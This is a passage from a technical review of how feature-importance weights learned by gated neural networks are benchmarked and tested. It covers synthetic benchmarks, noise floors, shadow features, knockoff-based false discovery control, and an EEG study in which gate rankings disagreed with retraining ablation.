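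The network behind the gate causes much of the trouble. On RING, the neural networks' AUC on new cases approached 0.5 with more than 32 features. Without early stopping, an ordinary network could memorise all 1,000 labels from 64 features of pure noise. Importance weights trained with such a network partly reflect how it memorised noise, and there is little reason to expect them to reflect the signal. A 12-hour automatic search for better settings on each data set did not help much, giving AUCs of 0.570 on RING and 0.576 on XOR.

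The scores also depend on the implementation. In the study's preprint, *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (2023), the softmax gate scored 14.4 on RING and 22.0 on XOR, and the sigmoid gate scored 21.2 and 67.4. The data were generated the same way, but one listed difference is that weight decay on the network was a thousand times stronger in the preprint. Weight decay affects how the product of gate and network weights is split between the two, so the stronger decay could have changed the gate weights directly and also affected how well the network learned.

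A fifth data set, DAG, has seven features that cause the outcome and 74 that are associated with it only through shared causes. The best method, a version of SHAP for random forests, placed an average of two of the seven causes in its top seven, and the sigmoid gate placed about one. Low counts like these should be expected from any method that learns only from associations.

Passemiers and colleagues also ranked 21 methods on 11 real data sets by the accuracy of a random forest trained on the selected features. The sigmoid gate did much better here, with an average rank of 7.8, compared with 12.7 for the softmax gate and 6.3 for random forests, which ranked best. Most of the differences in accuracy were tiny, though, because these data sets have many useful features. The test may also favor random forests, since it uses a random forest to evaluate the features each method selects.

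### Extra features in real data

Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, object that pure noise is unrealistic and too easy to reject. They added one of three kinds of extra feature to 12 real data sets: random noise, original features corrupted with noise, or "second-order" features, which are products of two original ones. Each method selected as many features as the data set originally had, and the researchers trained a neural network on the selection. Since a product can be more useful than either of its factors, the benchmark has no list of right answers. It scores the network's accuracy, which tests the risk-based importance of the whole selection rather than of single features.

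The table shows average ranks (lower is better) over the 12 data sets when three quarters of the features were extra and the final classifier was an ordinary feedforward network.

| Selection method | Random | Corrupted | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all features) | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |
| Univariate test | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
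| Group lasso on the first layer | 4.41 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |

The univariate test, which scores each feature separately, is among the best methods when the added features are noise, but among the worst when they are corrupted copies of real features. A slightly noisy copy of a strong feature still scores higher than a weak original, so the test probably selects many redundant features. On a forest-type data set with added second-order features, a network trained on the features the test selected had 48.8% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for a network trained on all the features.

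Deep Lasso is the method that Cherepanova and colleagues introduce. It measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in a feature,

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2},$$

and adds the sum of these scores over all features to the training objective as a penalty. After training, $I_j$ is the feature's importance. For a gated network this has a real advantage over reading the importance weight: $I_j$ does not depend on how a coefficient is divided between the gate and the network.

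The score $I_j$ still has the other difficulties. In a logistic classifier with coefficients $b_j$, the derivative for case $i$ is proportional to $(\hat y_i-y_i)\,b_j$, so $I_j$ equals $|b_j|$ times a factor that is the same for every feature. Copies of a feature can therefore still split the score between them, and suppressors can still rank high. The benchmark would hardly reveal either problem, because a suppressor that improves accuracy counts in a method's favour.

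### Syn1 to Syn6

Many papers on weights that differ from case to case use the same six artificial data sets. Each has 11 independent features with a standard normal distribution, and the probability of class 1 is $1/(1+e^{U})$. The first three define $U$ with one formula for all cases:

- **Syn1:** $U=X_1X_2$
- **Syn2:** $U=X_3^2+X_4^2+X_5^2+X_6^2-4$
- **Syn3:** $U=X_9+|X_8|+e^{-X_{10}}-10\sin(X_7/5)-2.4$

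In the other three datasets, the sign of $X_{11}$ determines which of two rules applies. Syn4 follows Syn1 when $X_{11}$ is negative and Syn2 otherwise. Syn5 switches between Syn1 and Syn3, and Syn6 between Syn2 and Syn3.

Arık and Pfister (2019) mainly report how well TabNet predicts. Its AUCs were 0.682 on Syn1 and 0.776 on Syn4, close to those of a network given only the relevant features (0.686 and 0.774) and far above those of one given all 11 features (0.578 and 0.558). They also show pictures of the weights for Syn2 and Syn4, in which the irrelevant features have weights of almost zero. They trained the models for these pictures on 10 million cases, a thousand times as many as the models used for the AUCs, because this made the weights sharper.

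Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, score the selection directly. Their method trains two networks together. One computes a weight $m_j$ between 0 and 1 for each feature of each case, and the other predicts the class from

$$z_j=m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\hat x_j,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is a random draw from the feature's overall distribution. A penalty on the weights starts at zero and grows during training. As with the noise that Pad and colleagues add, the random part stops the network from undoing a small weight. A feature counts as selected if its weight exceeds 0.5.

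The table gives the median true positive and false discovery rates over 20 runs, in per cent. INVASE and REAL-x are older methods that also pair a network that selects features with one that makes predictions.

| | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-x | Random forest | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
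| Syn3 | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |
| Syn4 | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 67 / 40 | 58 / 55 |
| Syn5 | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 67 / 40 | 56 / 50 |
| Syn6 | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

Random forests and the lasso each produce one ranking for all cases, and Ellinson and colleagues set the number of features to select. On Syn6, the true positive rate of such a ranking is 60% at best, because a list of five that includes $X_{11}$ has four places left for two groups of four features, and only one group matters in any given case. Both methods reached that limit, which also applies to a gate with fixed importance weights.

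On the switched data sets, INVASE marked $X_{11}$ as important in only about 51% of cases. Correcting that one feature would have raised INVASE's true positive rate to at least 99.8% on all three data sets. INVASE replaces unselected features with zero, and its two networks can use the zeros as a code. If the selecting network removes $X_{11}$ whenever it is positive, the predicting network can use the zero as a signal that the value was positive, so no information is lost. So when weights vary from case to case, a weight of zero does not prove that the classifier doesn't use the feature. Hide&Seek replaces features with plausible values instead of zeros, and its median success rate on $X_{11}$ was 100%.

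Ellinson and colleagues then gave every pair of features the same correlation, from 0 to 0.9, and Hide&Seek had the best average score at every level. For a harder test, they used real credit card records, in which bills from consecutive months are highly correlated, and generated class labels from the same six formulas. On Syn2, Hide&Seek found only 67% of the relevant features, with 26% false discoveries, while INVASE made no errors. Yet Hide&Seek predicted the labels better, with an AUC of 0.885 against 0.863. One month's bill can largely replace another's in a prediction, but only the month in the formula counts as correct when the selected features are scored.

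### Recording where each feature came from

A benchmark can distinguish such substitutions from real errors if it records which informative features each derived feature comes from. Cherpitel, Bäck and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Induced Bias and Search Dynamics in Multiobjective Unsupervised Feature Selection*, generate a three-class data set that includes this record. It has six kinds of feature: informative features, linear functions of them, non-linear functions of them, Gaussian noise, structured noise that forms clusters unrelated to the classes, and "sweeps", each of which is a series of copies of one informative feature with increasing noise.

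The set of informative features is called the "naive ground truth", because a derived feature may be more compact or more predictive than its parents. In one test, a method repeatedly left out informative feature 1, which an ordinary answer key would count as a miss. But the record of which features were derived from which showed that the method had selected feature 80, a descendant of feature 1, so little information was lost. The record also revealed the opposite error, where a selection included the same information several times.

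The study is about choosing features without class labels and does not test importance weights. Its sweeps would still be a good test of them, because the order of the copies' separating power is known. If the original has a d-prime of 2 and a copy adds independent noise with $k$ times the within-class standard deviation, the copy's d-prime is $2/\sqrt{1+k^2}$. This gives 1.79, 1.41 and 0.89 for $k$ = 0.5, 1 and 2. Weights that reflect marginal power should decrease as $k$ increases, while weights that reflect conditional power should be near zero for all the copies.

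### Limits of the benchmarks

Artificial features tend to be less correlated and less skewed than real ones. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which describes a model trained on artificial data to estimate feature importance, compares 500 of its training sets with 11 real ones. The average absolute correlation between features was 0.14 in the artificial sets and 0.27 in the real ones, and average skewness was 0.9 and 2.3, respectively. Some benchmarks also omit redundant and repeated features. One in *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) tests whether a model's attention scores find the important features among noise, so it can't show how those scores treat redundant ones. *SelectArena* (2026), a new benchmark, uses real tabular data instead, but real data rarely come with a known answer for each feature.

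Researchers can also tune a method to a benchmark, knowingly or not. TabNet's settings, including the strength of the penalty that makes its masks sparse, differ between the Syn data sets. Ellinson and colleagues point out that INVASE and L2X, another method of the same type, use different activation functions for different Syn sets. Someone with a single real data set and no known answers cannot make such choices.

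The most serious gap for importance weights is that nearly all these scores ignore how much each feature contributes. In Syn3, all four features count equally, but the variances of their terms in the log-odds are 4.67 for $X_{10}$, 3.84 for $X_7$, 1 for $X_9$ and 0.36 for $X_8$. A method could give $X_8$ the largest weight and still get a perfect score. The display data from Kamalov and colleagues come closer to a graded test, because some segments light up for most characters and others for only a few, but their comparison used ANDOR instead.

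Syn2 could be used to test the sizes of the weights without any new data. Its four relevant features are interchangeable, so a sound measure of importance should score them equally, apart from sampling error. If the weights differ widely and their order changes when the network is retrained from a new random start, the differences come from training, not separating power. Li and Sun's parallel weights failed a similar test on their first mock set.

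## Noise floors and minimum-importance thresholds

Unlike an artificial benchmark, a real data set does not come with a list of its irrelevant features, so anyone interpreting importance weights learned from it must decide how large a weight has to be to be meaningful.

### Fixed thresholds

Li and Sun's rule is to ignore features whose weight is below a fixed 5% of the average. Since the average is $1/F$ for $F$ features, the threshold is 0.0167 with three features, 0.0071 with seven, and would be 0.00006 with 840.

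This rule has no defined error rate because it doesn't account for how much weight an irrelevant feature gets by chance. Even if all the features were useless, their softmax weights would still sum to 1, so at least one feature would pass.

Whether the classifier drops a feature also depends on how many features there are. Suppose a strong feature has a score of 4 and a useless one has a score of 0. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the threshold is 0.025, so the classifier drops the useless feature. With a second useless feature, also scored 0, each useless feature has a weight of 0.0177, but the threshold falls to 0.0167, so the classifier keeps both.

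The other rule that Li and Sun tried keeps only inputs with above-average weights. Unless all the weights are equal, it discards at least one input, however good the inputs are. Li and Sun give the average as 1/7, but they list six inputs, which would make it 1/6. An input with a weight of 0.15 would pass a threshold of 1/7 but fail one of 1/6.

No threshold helps if the weights are in the wrong order. Ortiz, Gallego-Molina and colleagues (2026), in *DualFlexKAN*, trained a network with one attention weight per feature on a standard test problem called Friedman #1. It has ten features, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the usual formula for the outcome is

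$$y=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5+\text{noise}.$$

The irrelevant $x_7$ received slightly more weight than $x_4$, so any threshold that keeps $x_4$ also keeps $x_7$. Yet $x_4$ is the strongest feature in the formula, accounting for 35% of the variance of the noise-free outcome, compared with 27% each for $x_1$ and $x_2$ even when their interaction is counted in full for both.

Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to chance correlations in a finite sample. Their benchmark version of this problem has 5,000 cases, enough that an irrelevant feature typically has a correlation of only about 0.014 with the outcome. With the usual amount of noise, the correlation for $x_4$ is about 0.58. Chance correlation is therefore an unlikely explanation unless the test used far fewer cases. The later layers may instead have compensated for a small weight on $x_4$, as layers after any gate can.

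### Probes and shadow features

The five irrelevant features in the Friedman data show how much weight a feature can get without carrying any information. With real data, one can add irrelevant features, called probes, and use the largest weight among them as a noise floor.

Suppose an irrelevant feature and $m$ probes are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change the probabilities of the possible results. Each of the $m+1$ is then equally likely to get the largest weight, so the irrelevant feature beats all the probes with probability $1/(m+1)$. This error rate is 5% with 19 probes and 1% with 99.

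That rate applies to each feature separately. If the data contain ten irrelevant features and 19 probes, all exchangeable, the chance that at least one irrelevant feature ranks above every probe is 10/29, or 34%.

Exchangeability also requires the probes to have the same starting weights, penalties and kind of distribution as the real features. In a sequential architecture, they need random positions in the order, because a probe at the end of the sequence trains on different cases from a feature at the start.

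Shuffling the real data is an easy way to match the distributions. *Nonparametric Feature Selection by Random Forests and Deep Neural Networks* (Mao, Peng and Wang, 2022) uses shuffled copies, called "shadow features", to correct a known bias in random forests, which favour features with many distinct values. They give each case a second set of feature values, taken from a randomly chosen case. The shadow features keep their correlations with each other but lose any connection to the outcome. They then train a forest on both sets, subtract each shadow feature's importance from that of its original, and average the difference over many repetitions.

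Boruta, which Kursa and Rudnicki published in 2010, repeatedly tests features against shadow features. Each round shuffles the data again, trains a new forest and records a hit for every feature that beats the best shadow. It then compares the number of hits with what a fair coin would produce. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses only 2% of the time, so 15 hits in 20 rounds is evidence that a feature matters.

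However, all the rounds use the same cases and labels. If an irrelevant feature is associated with the label by chance in this sample, it has that advantage in every round. Suppose there are 20 irrelevant features and 20 shadows, and each one's score depends only on the strength of its chance association with the label. An irrelevant feature then has a 3.4% chance of an association strong enough to win more than half of all rounds. On average, about 0.7 of the 20 features would eventually pass, and running more rounds would not prevent this.

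Mao and colleagues warn against selecting features by importance alone. They use the corrected scores only to rank the features, then test whether a forest trained on the first few features makes errors with the same distribution as a forest trained on all of them.

### Shuffled labels

Another way to find a floor is to shuffle the labels, retrain the network and record each feature's weight. Altmann and colleagues proposed this for random forests in 2010 and called the results "null importance". If $b$ of $B$ shuffled runs give a feature at least as much weight as the real run did, its p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, so 19 shuffled runs are enough to reach $p = 0.05$. For the EEG decoder with 840 weights, this would take far less training than removing each input in turn.

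The features themselves do not change, so they keep their distributions and their correlations with one another, and each feature gets its own floor.

Softmax weights cause a problem here because they sum to 1 even when the labels are random. In Li and Sun's first mock data set, which has four informative features, the weights would average 0.25 with shuffled labels. With the real labels, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each had a weight of about 0.18 in the parallel version, so they would fall below the null average even though both separate the classes well. Applying the test to the whole coefficient, $s_jw_j$, avoids this problem because the coefficients shrink towards zero when the labels are random.

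Shuffling also removes the signal from every feature at once. If the other features explain 80% of the variance of an outcome in a linear regression, only 20% is noise in the real run, but all of it is noise in the shuffled runs. This makes the floor about 2.2 times too high, so weak features may fall below it.

### Why an independent probe is too easy to beat

Redundant features create the opposite problem. In a linear regression, the outcome may depend on $x_1$, while a standardised feature $x_2$ has a correlation of $r$ with $x_1$ but adds nothing to it. The true coefficients of $x_2$ and an independent probe are then both zero, but the sampling variance of the estimated coefficient is $1/(1-r^2)$ times as large for $x_2$ as for the probe.

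At $r=0.9$, the estimates for $x_2$ vary 2.3 times as much as those for a probe, so $x_2$ has about a 36% chance of ranking above all 19 probes, instead of 5%.

Incomplete fitting makes this worse. If training stops early or a penalty shrinks the coefficient of $x_1$, some of the signal in $x_1$ remains unexplained. Because $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$, it can account for part of that signal, but an independent probe cannot. More data would not remove this advantage, so a fair comparison needs a probe that is also correlated with $x_1$.

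### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, construct such rivals. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, made without looking at the labels. It has the same correlations with all the other features as its original does, and the knockoffs have the same correlations with each other as the originals do. The correlation between a feature and its own knockoff is $1-s_j$, where $s_j$ should be as large as possible so that the two are easy to tell apart. (This $s_j$ is not an importance weight.)

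The maximum $s_j$ depends on the correlations between the real features. With two features and the same value of $s$ for both, the maximum is the smaller of 1 and $2(1-r)$. At $r=0.5$, the knockoff of $x_2$ can be uncorrelated with $x_2$ and still have a correlation of 0.5 with $x_1$. At $r=0.9$, the knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original, which makes it hard for even a strong feature to get a clearly higher importance than its knockoff.

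The next step is to train one model on all the features and knockoffs, and calculate a statistic for each pair, such as

$$W_j=|b_j|-|\tilde b_j|,$$

where $b_j$ is the coefficient of the feature and $\tilde b_j$ is that of its knockoff. Any measure works if swapping the feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of $W_j$. For a feature that adds nothing to the others, a positive value is exactly as likely as a negative one. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many useless features have large positive values.

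For a target rate $q$, the stricter version of the method, called knockoff+, selects every feature with $W_j\ge T$, where $T$ is the smallest value of $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

Barber and Candès prove that, for linear regression, the false discovery rate averaged over repeated samples is then at most $q$. *Panning for Gold* (2016) extends the method to any relationship between the features and the label, but requires knowing the joint distribution of the features.

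Because of the "1 +", the numerator is at least 1, so at a 10% target the denominator must be at least 10. The method therefore selects either ten or more features or none. If one knockoff's importance exceeds its original feature's by at least $T$, the minimum rises to 20. With only six or seven inputs, as in Li and Sun's classifiers, the method could never select anything at this target.

Leaving out the "1 +" allows shorter lists but weakens the guarantee. Barber and Candès then prove only that the average of

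$$\frac{\text{false selections}}{\text{all selections}+1/q}$$

is at most $q$. At $q=0.1$, a method that always selected one irrelevant feature and nothing else would score 1/11, or 0.09, and satisfy this bound despite being wrong every time.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoff+ to a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. The study tested 512 of these features on sentences from a sentiment data set, and 129 passed at a 10% target. Under the formula, at most 11 knockoffs can have won by the same margin, since 12 would have given 13/129, just over 10%.

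Knockoffs also remove much of the difficulty of interpreting a gate's weights, because the guarantee requires only that $W_j$ be a symmetric measure of importance, not a good one. A gate whose weights mostly reflect their starting values would still keep to the target rate if each feature and its knockoff started alike, but it would find very few of the relevant features.

### DeepPINK

Finding few relevant features is what happened when Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, fed features and knockoffs into an ordinary network. Their remedy is a gate that makes each feature compete directly with its knockoff. It combines the pair into a single number,

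$$z_jx_j+\tilde z_j\tilde x_j,$$

and passes only this number to the rest of the network. The weights $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$ start out equal. After training, the statistic is

$$W_j=v_j^2\,(z_j^2-\tilde z_j^2),$$

where $v_j$ is the product of the later weight matrices along the paths from pair $j$ to the output.

This also deals with the simplest form of the scale problem, because halving both gate weights and doubling the next weight leaves $W_j$ unchanged. But multiplying the weight matrices ignores the non-linear units between them, so $v_j$ is an exact measure of a pair's influence only in a linear network.

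In the simulations, the outcome was either a linear function of the relevant features or the cube of such a function, with 1,000 cases and a target rate of 20%. The table gives the share of relevant features that each method found.

| Features | Ordinary network, linear | DeepPINK, linear | Ordinary network, cubic | DeepPINK, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.00 |
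| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

DeepPINK's false discovery rate never exceeded 13% in this test, but the features were only mildly correlated. Lu and colleagues specified the inverse of the covariance matrix, and inverting it gives a correlation of about −0.4 between neighbouring features and zero between all other pairs. So the test does not show how DeepPINK handles features that are nearly copies of each other.

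### The Neural Gaussian Mirror

Knockoffs require a good model of how the features are distributed. Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, avoid this by adding noise to the real feature. They replace $x_j$ with two versions, $x_j+c_jz_j$ and $x_j-c_jz_j$, where $z_j$ is random Gaussian noise. If $L^+$ and $L^-$ are the importance scores of the two versions, with their signs, the statistic is

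$$M_j=|L^++L^-|-|L^+-L^-|.$$

In a linear model the scores are coefficients, and

$$L^+(x_j+c_jz_j)+L^-(x_j-c_jz_j)=(L^++L^-)\,x_j+(L^+-L^-)\,c_jz_j.$$

$M_j$ compares the feature's coefficient with that of the added noise. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 give an $M_j$ of 1.4, while scores of 0.1 and −0.3 give −0.2.

The size of the noise, $c_j$, makes the comparison fair. In the linear case, $c_j^2$ equals the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For the redundant $x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.19. The coefficient of noise with such a small variance is as hard to estimate as that of $x_2$, so $x_2$ loses its advantage over an ordinary probe. For neural networks, Xing and colleagues choose $c_j$ with a more general measure of dependence. Their threshold omits the "1 +". The proof for linear models applies only in the limit of very many features.

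The comparison with DeepPINK used a target false discovery rate of 10% and linear data with 1,000 cases and 2,000 features, 30 of them relevant. Each cell gives the false discovery rate, then the share of relevant features found. The screened version first uses a third of the data to discard unpromising features.

| Partial correlation | DeepPINK | Mirror | Mirror with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
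| 0 | 0.146 / 0.787 | 0.017 / 0.842 | 0.076 / 0.798 |
| 0.4 | 0.096 / 0.800 | 0.014 / 0.810 | 0.072 / 0.798 |
| 0.8 | 0.177 / 0.740 | 0.330 / 0.815 | 0.063 / 0.798 |

At 0.8, a third of the unscreened mirror's selections were false. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of constructing the mirrored features. DeepPINK exceeded the target in two of these three rows.

The first column gives partial correlations, which are easy to mistake for ordinary correlations. A partial correlation is the correlation between two features after accounting for all the others. With 2,000 features and a partial correlation of size 0.8 between every pair, the ordinary correlation between two features is only about −0.0005. In this design, each feature is predictable from all the others together, but no two features are near-copies.

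A test on genetic variants from 292 tomato plants is more realistic, because the features are real and only the outcome is artificial. With 2,000 variants and a target false discovery rate of 20%, the actual rate was 24% for DeepPINK, and 30% and 35% for two screened versions of the mirror. With 100 variants, all three stayed below 20%.

### Recent work on neural networks

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, apply knockoffs to classifiers, so their test is more relevant to importance weights than the regression tests above. They train the network with many L1 penalties and record the largest penalty at which each weight stays nonzero. A feature's score is the sum of these penalties over its first-layer weights.

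With 100 normally distributed features, 33 of them relevant, and a target false discovery rate of 10%, this method found 43% of the relevant features and made no false selections. A version that also uses the later layers found 94%, with a false discovery rate of 15%. Combining the selections from ten training runs of each version found 97%, with no false selections.

The evidence for error control is weaker than these figures suggest. The threshold omits the "1 +", and Liao and colleagues give no guarantee for the combined selections. In a three-class version with ten relevant features, 29% of the combined selections were false. They also report error rates above the target for skewed features. All the simulated features are independent, so the simulations do not test redundancy.

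Their comparison with DeepPINK is also hard to interpret. DeepPINK selected only three features, two of them irrelevant, whereas in Lu and colleagues' own tests it selected nearly all the relevant ones. Knockoff+ cannot select exactly three features at a 10% target, so the comparison must have used a looser threshold.

In *GRIP2*, Zou and Tian (2026) focus on strongly correlated features. When several features can stand in for one another, the choice of penalty strength may determine which one the network uses. They therefore vary both the strength and the shape of the penalty during one training run, and average the length of each feature's first-layer weights over all the settings. A feature the network needs should stay active under most settings. They also apply weight decay to the later layers so that rescaling the weights can't offset the penalty. In their experiments, the method kept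 finding relevant features under strong correlation and heavy noise, where other neural methods did poorly.

The knockoffs can also be the weak point, since the guarantee fails if they do not match the real features. *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) generates them with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, to capture more complicated dependence. In simulations, this found more relevant features than knockoffs from an autoencoder while keeping to the target rate.

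### What passing a floor means

A noise floor tests whether a feature has any importance but doesn't measure how much it has. With 50,000 cases in each class, as in Li and Sun's training sets, the class means of a feature with a d-prime of only 0.02 differ by about three standard errors. The feature would usually pass a significance test at the 5% level, although its AUC is 0.506.

The margin by which a feature passes the threshold doesn't measure how useful the feature is either. If two features are equally useful, the one more strongly correlated with other features has a knockoff that resembles it more, so its $W_j$ tends to be smaller.

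Whether a redundant feature should pass depends on which kind of importance is being tested. Raskutti and colleagues point out that knockoffs test conditional importance. Training a classifier on one feature at a time and comparing it with shuffled labels tests marginal importance. Given plenty of data, and enough features for knockoff+ to select any, a noisy copy such as $x_{10}$ beside $x_1$ should pass the marginal test and fail the knockoff test, while a suppressor should do the opposite.

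Exact copies of a feature fail the knockoff test however well they separate the classes. The knockoff of one copy must have the same correlation with the other copy as the original does, which is 1, so it is identical to both. $W_j$ therefore doesn't systematically favor the original or its knockoff. If one of the copies is deleted before the knockoffs are constructed, the other can pass.

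## Learned weights compared with retraining and other checks

A noise floor shows which features have more weight than chance would give them, but not whether those features are ranked correctly. The standard way to check the ranking on real data is retraining ablation, which means removing one feature, training a new network from scratch and measuring how much accuracy drops. The drop reflects what the feature adds to all the others, so this check measures conditional rather than marginal separating power. The result also depends on how well the new network can use the remaining features.

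Setting one feature's gate to zero in a trained gated network, and leaving everything else unchanged, takes less computation than retraining. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) does this with a model that forecasts deaths in armed conflicts. The two checks can disagree about redundant features because zeroing a gate measures how much one trained network relies on a feature, while retraining measures whether a network can predict as well without it. Suppose the outcome always equals $x_1$, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and $x_2$ is an exact copy. A network that predicts $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ makes no errors. Setting the gate of $x_2$ to zero halves every prediction and raises the mean squared error to 0.25. A network retrained without $x_2$ would double the coefficient of $x_1$ and still make no errors.

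The formula in *DynAttn* also averages the relative change in squared error over individual forecasts, so a few forecasts that were almost perfect to begin with can determine a feature's score. A forecast whose squared error rises from 0.01 to 1 contributes 99 to the average, while one whose squared error falls from 100 to 50 contributes only −0.5.

### The EEG gate study

Deshmukh and colleagues directly compared a gate with retraining ablation. They simulated three-second EEG recordings at five electrodes using the Jansen–Rit model, a set of equations for a small column of brain cortex. A network then estimated four of the model's parameters from each recording: the strength of the connections, the average input, the speed of the responses and the strength of inhibition.

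The network received seven features from each electrode. Total power measures the size of the signal, and skewness and kurtosis describe the distribution of its values. Dominant frequency and spectral slope describe its frequencies. Hjorth mobility is a kind of average frequency, calculated from how fast the signal changes relative to its size. Hjorth complexity compares the mobility of the signal's rate of change with the mobility of the signal. The gate gave each feature a single weight, shared across all five electrodes.

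Deshmukh and colleagues trained networks with a sigmoid gate, with a softmax gate and with no gate, then seven more networks, each with a different one of the seven features removed. They did this nine times, each time with new training data, for a total of 90 training runs. Accuracy is the $R^2$ on 250 new simulations, averaged over the four parameters. The gate scores in the table are the averages of weight times feature size described earlier, with ranks in brackets.

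| Feature | Drop in $R^2$ after retraining without it | Sigmoid gate score | Softmax gate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 (1) | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 (2) | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 (3) | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 (4) | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 (5) | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 (6) | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
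| Spectral slope | 0.002 (7) | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

Removing total signal power did five times as much damage as removing any other feature, yet this feature had the lowest score with the sigmoid gate and the second lowest with the softmax gate. The rank correlation between gate scores and ablation, averaged over the nine repetitions, was −0.607 for the sigmoid gate and −0.556 for the softmax gate. Both correlations have a p-value of 0.0039, the lowest this test can give with nine repetitions.

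The correlation stayed negative without total signal power, at −0.410 for both gates. Without dominant frequency as well, it was −0.300 and −0.333. Three of the features are practically tied in the ablation, with drops of 0.041 or 0.042, so their order means little. Even if they were ordered to match the sigmoid gate's ranking as closely as possible, the correlation between the two rankings in the table would be −0.39.

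Poor performance doesn't explain the result either. The average $R^2$ was 0.791 without a gate, 0.792 with the sigmoid gate and 0.761 with the softmax gate. Deshmukh and colleagues call the effect of gating on performance negligible, which is fair for the sigmoid gate. The softmax gate lowered $R^2$ about as much as removing Hjorth mobility did.

The nine repetitions show that training reliably produces this disagreement on this task. They are much weaker evidence about other tasks, because there are only seven features, all from one simulator. A random ordering of seven features would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.607 about 17% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that a gate can badly misrank features while the network predicts well, but not that gates tend to rank features backwards. Its network also estimates four continuous parameters, whereas a classifier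 only has to tell classes apart.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from the score. The correlations were weaker with the raw importance weights alone (−0.298 for the sigmoid gate and −0.214 for the softmax gate). Standardising gives every feature the same variance but not the same average absolute value, which is 0.80 for a normal distribution and 0.58 for a long-tailed one such as the standard log-normal. If all seven softmax weights were equal, features with these two distributions would score 0.114 and 0.083, a difference about two thirds as large as the gap between the highest and lowest softmax scores in the table. Total power and kurtosis, the two lowest-scoring features, could easily have long tails. Both gates' scores include the same average absolute values, which may also explain some of the agreement between the gates' rankings (a correlation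 of 0.643).

The gate weights and the ablation results can also differ because training maximises the probability density that the network assigns to the true parameters, while the ablation measures $R^2$. With normally distributed errors, raising $R^2$ from 0 to 0.5 and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 both halve the remaining variance, so they improve the training objective equally, even though the first gain in $R^2$ is ten times as large. A feature that sharpens an already good estimate can therefore matter a lot in training but very little in the ablation.

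Redundancy is another possible explanation, because removing a feature has little effect when others can replace it. Multiplying a recording by a constant changes its total power but none of the other six features (assuming the usual logarithmic scale for the spectral slope), so none of them can replace total power as a measure of the signal's size. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility, by contrast, both describe how fast the signal oscillates, which depends on one of the four parameters. Each could be very informative alone even if removing it has little effect.

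The published numbers show that the features overlap. If the features were statistically independent and every network made the best possible use of its inputs, the seven drops would add up to at least the full $R^2$ of 0.791, but they add up to only 0.379. This doesn't show which features overlap, or whether the gate's ranking is related to the overlap.

Removing groups of features would help to answer this. Removing dominant frequency, Hjorth mobility and spectral slope one at a time reduced performance by 0.012, 0.031 and 0.002, a total of 0.045. If removing all three together reduced it by much more than 0.045, the features would be substituting for one another. Training a network on each feature alone would show whether the gate instead reflects how well each feature separates the classes by itself. A run took about three minutes on a laptop, so testing all 127 possible sets of features,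 with nine repetitions each, would take only about 57 hours.

Redundancy could explain why the frequency features scored low in the ablation, but not why the gate gave total power so little weight. The rest of the network may have made up for the small weight by amplifying the feature. The gate might also have passed on information about total power through the other features' weights, because it calculates every weight from all seven features of the recording. For example, if it gives skewness a larger weight in strong recordings, the weighted skewness depends partly on signal strength. Deshmukh and colleagues did not test either possibility, and they say their study does not establish what the gate tracked.

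### Masks that contain the answer

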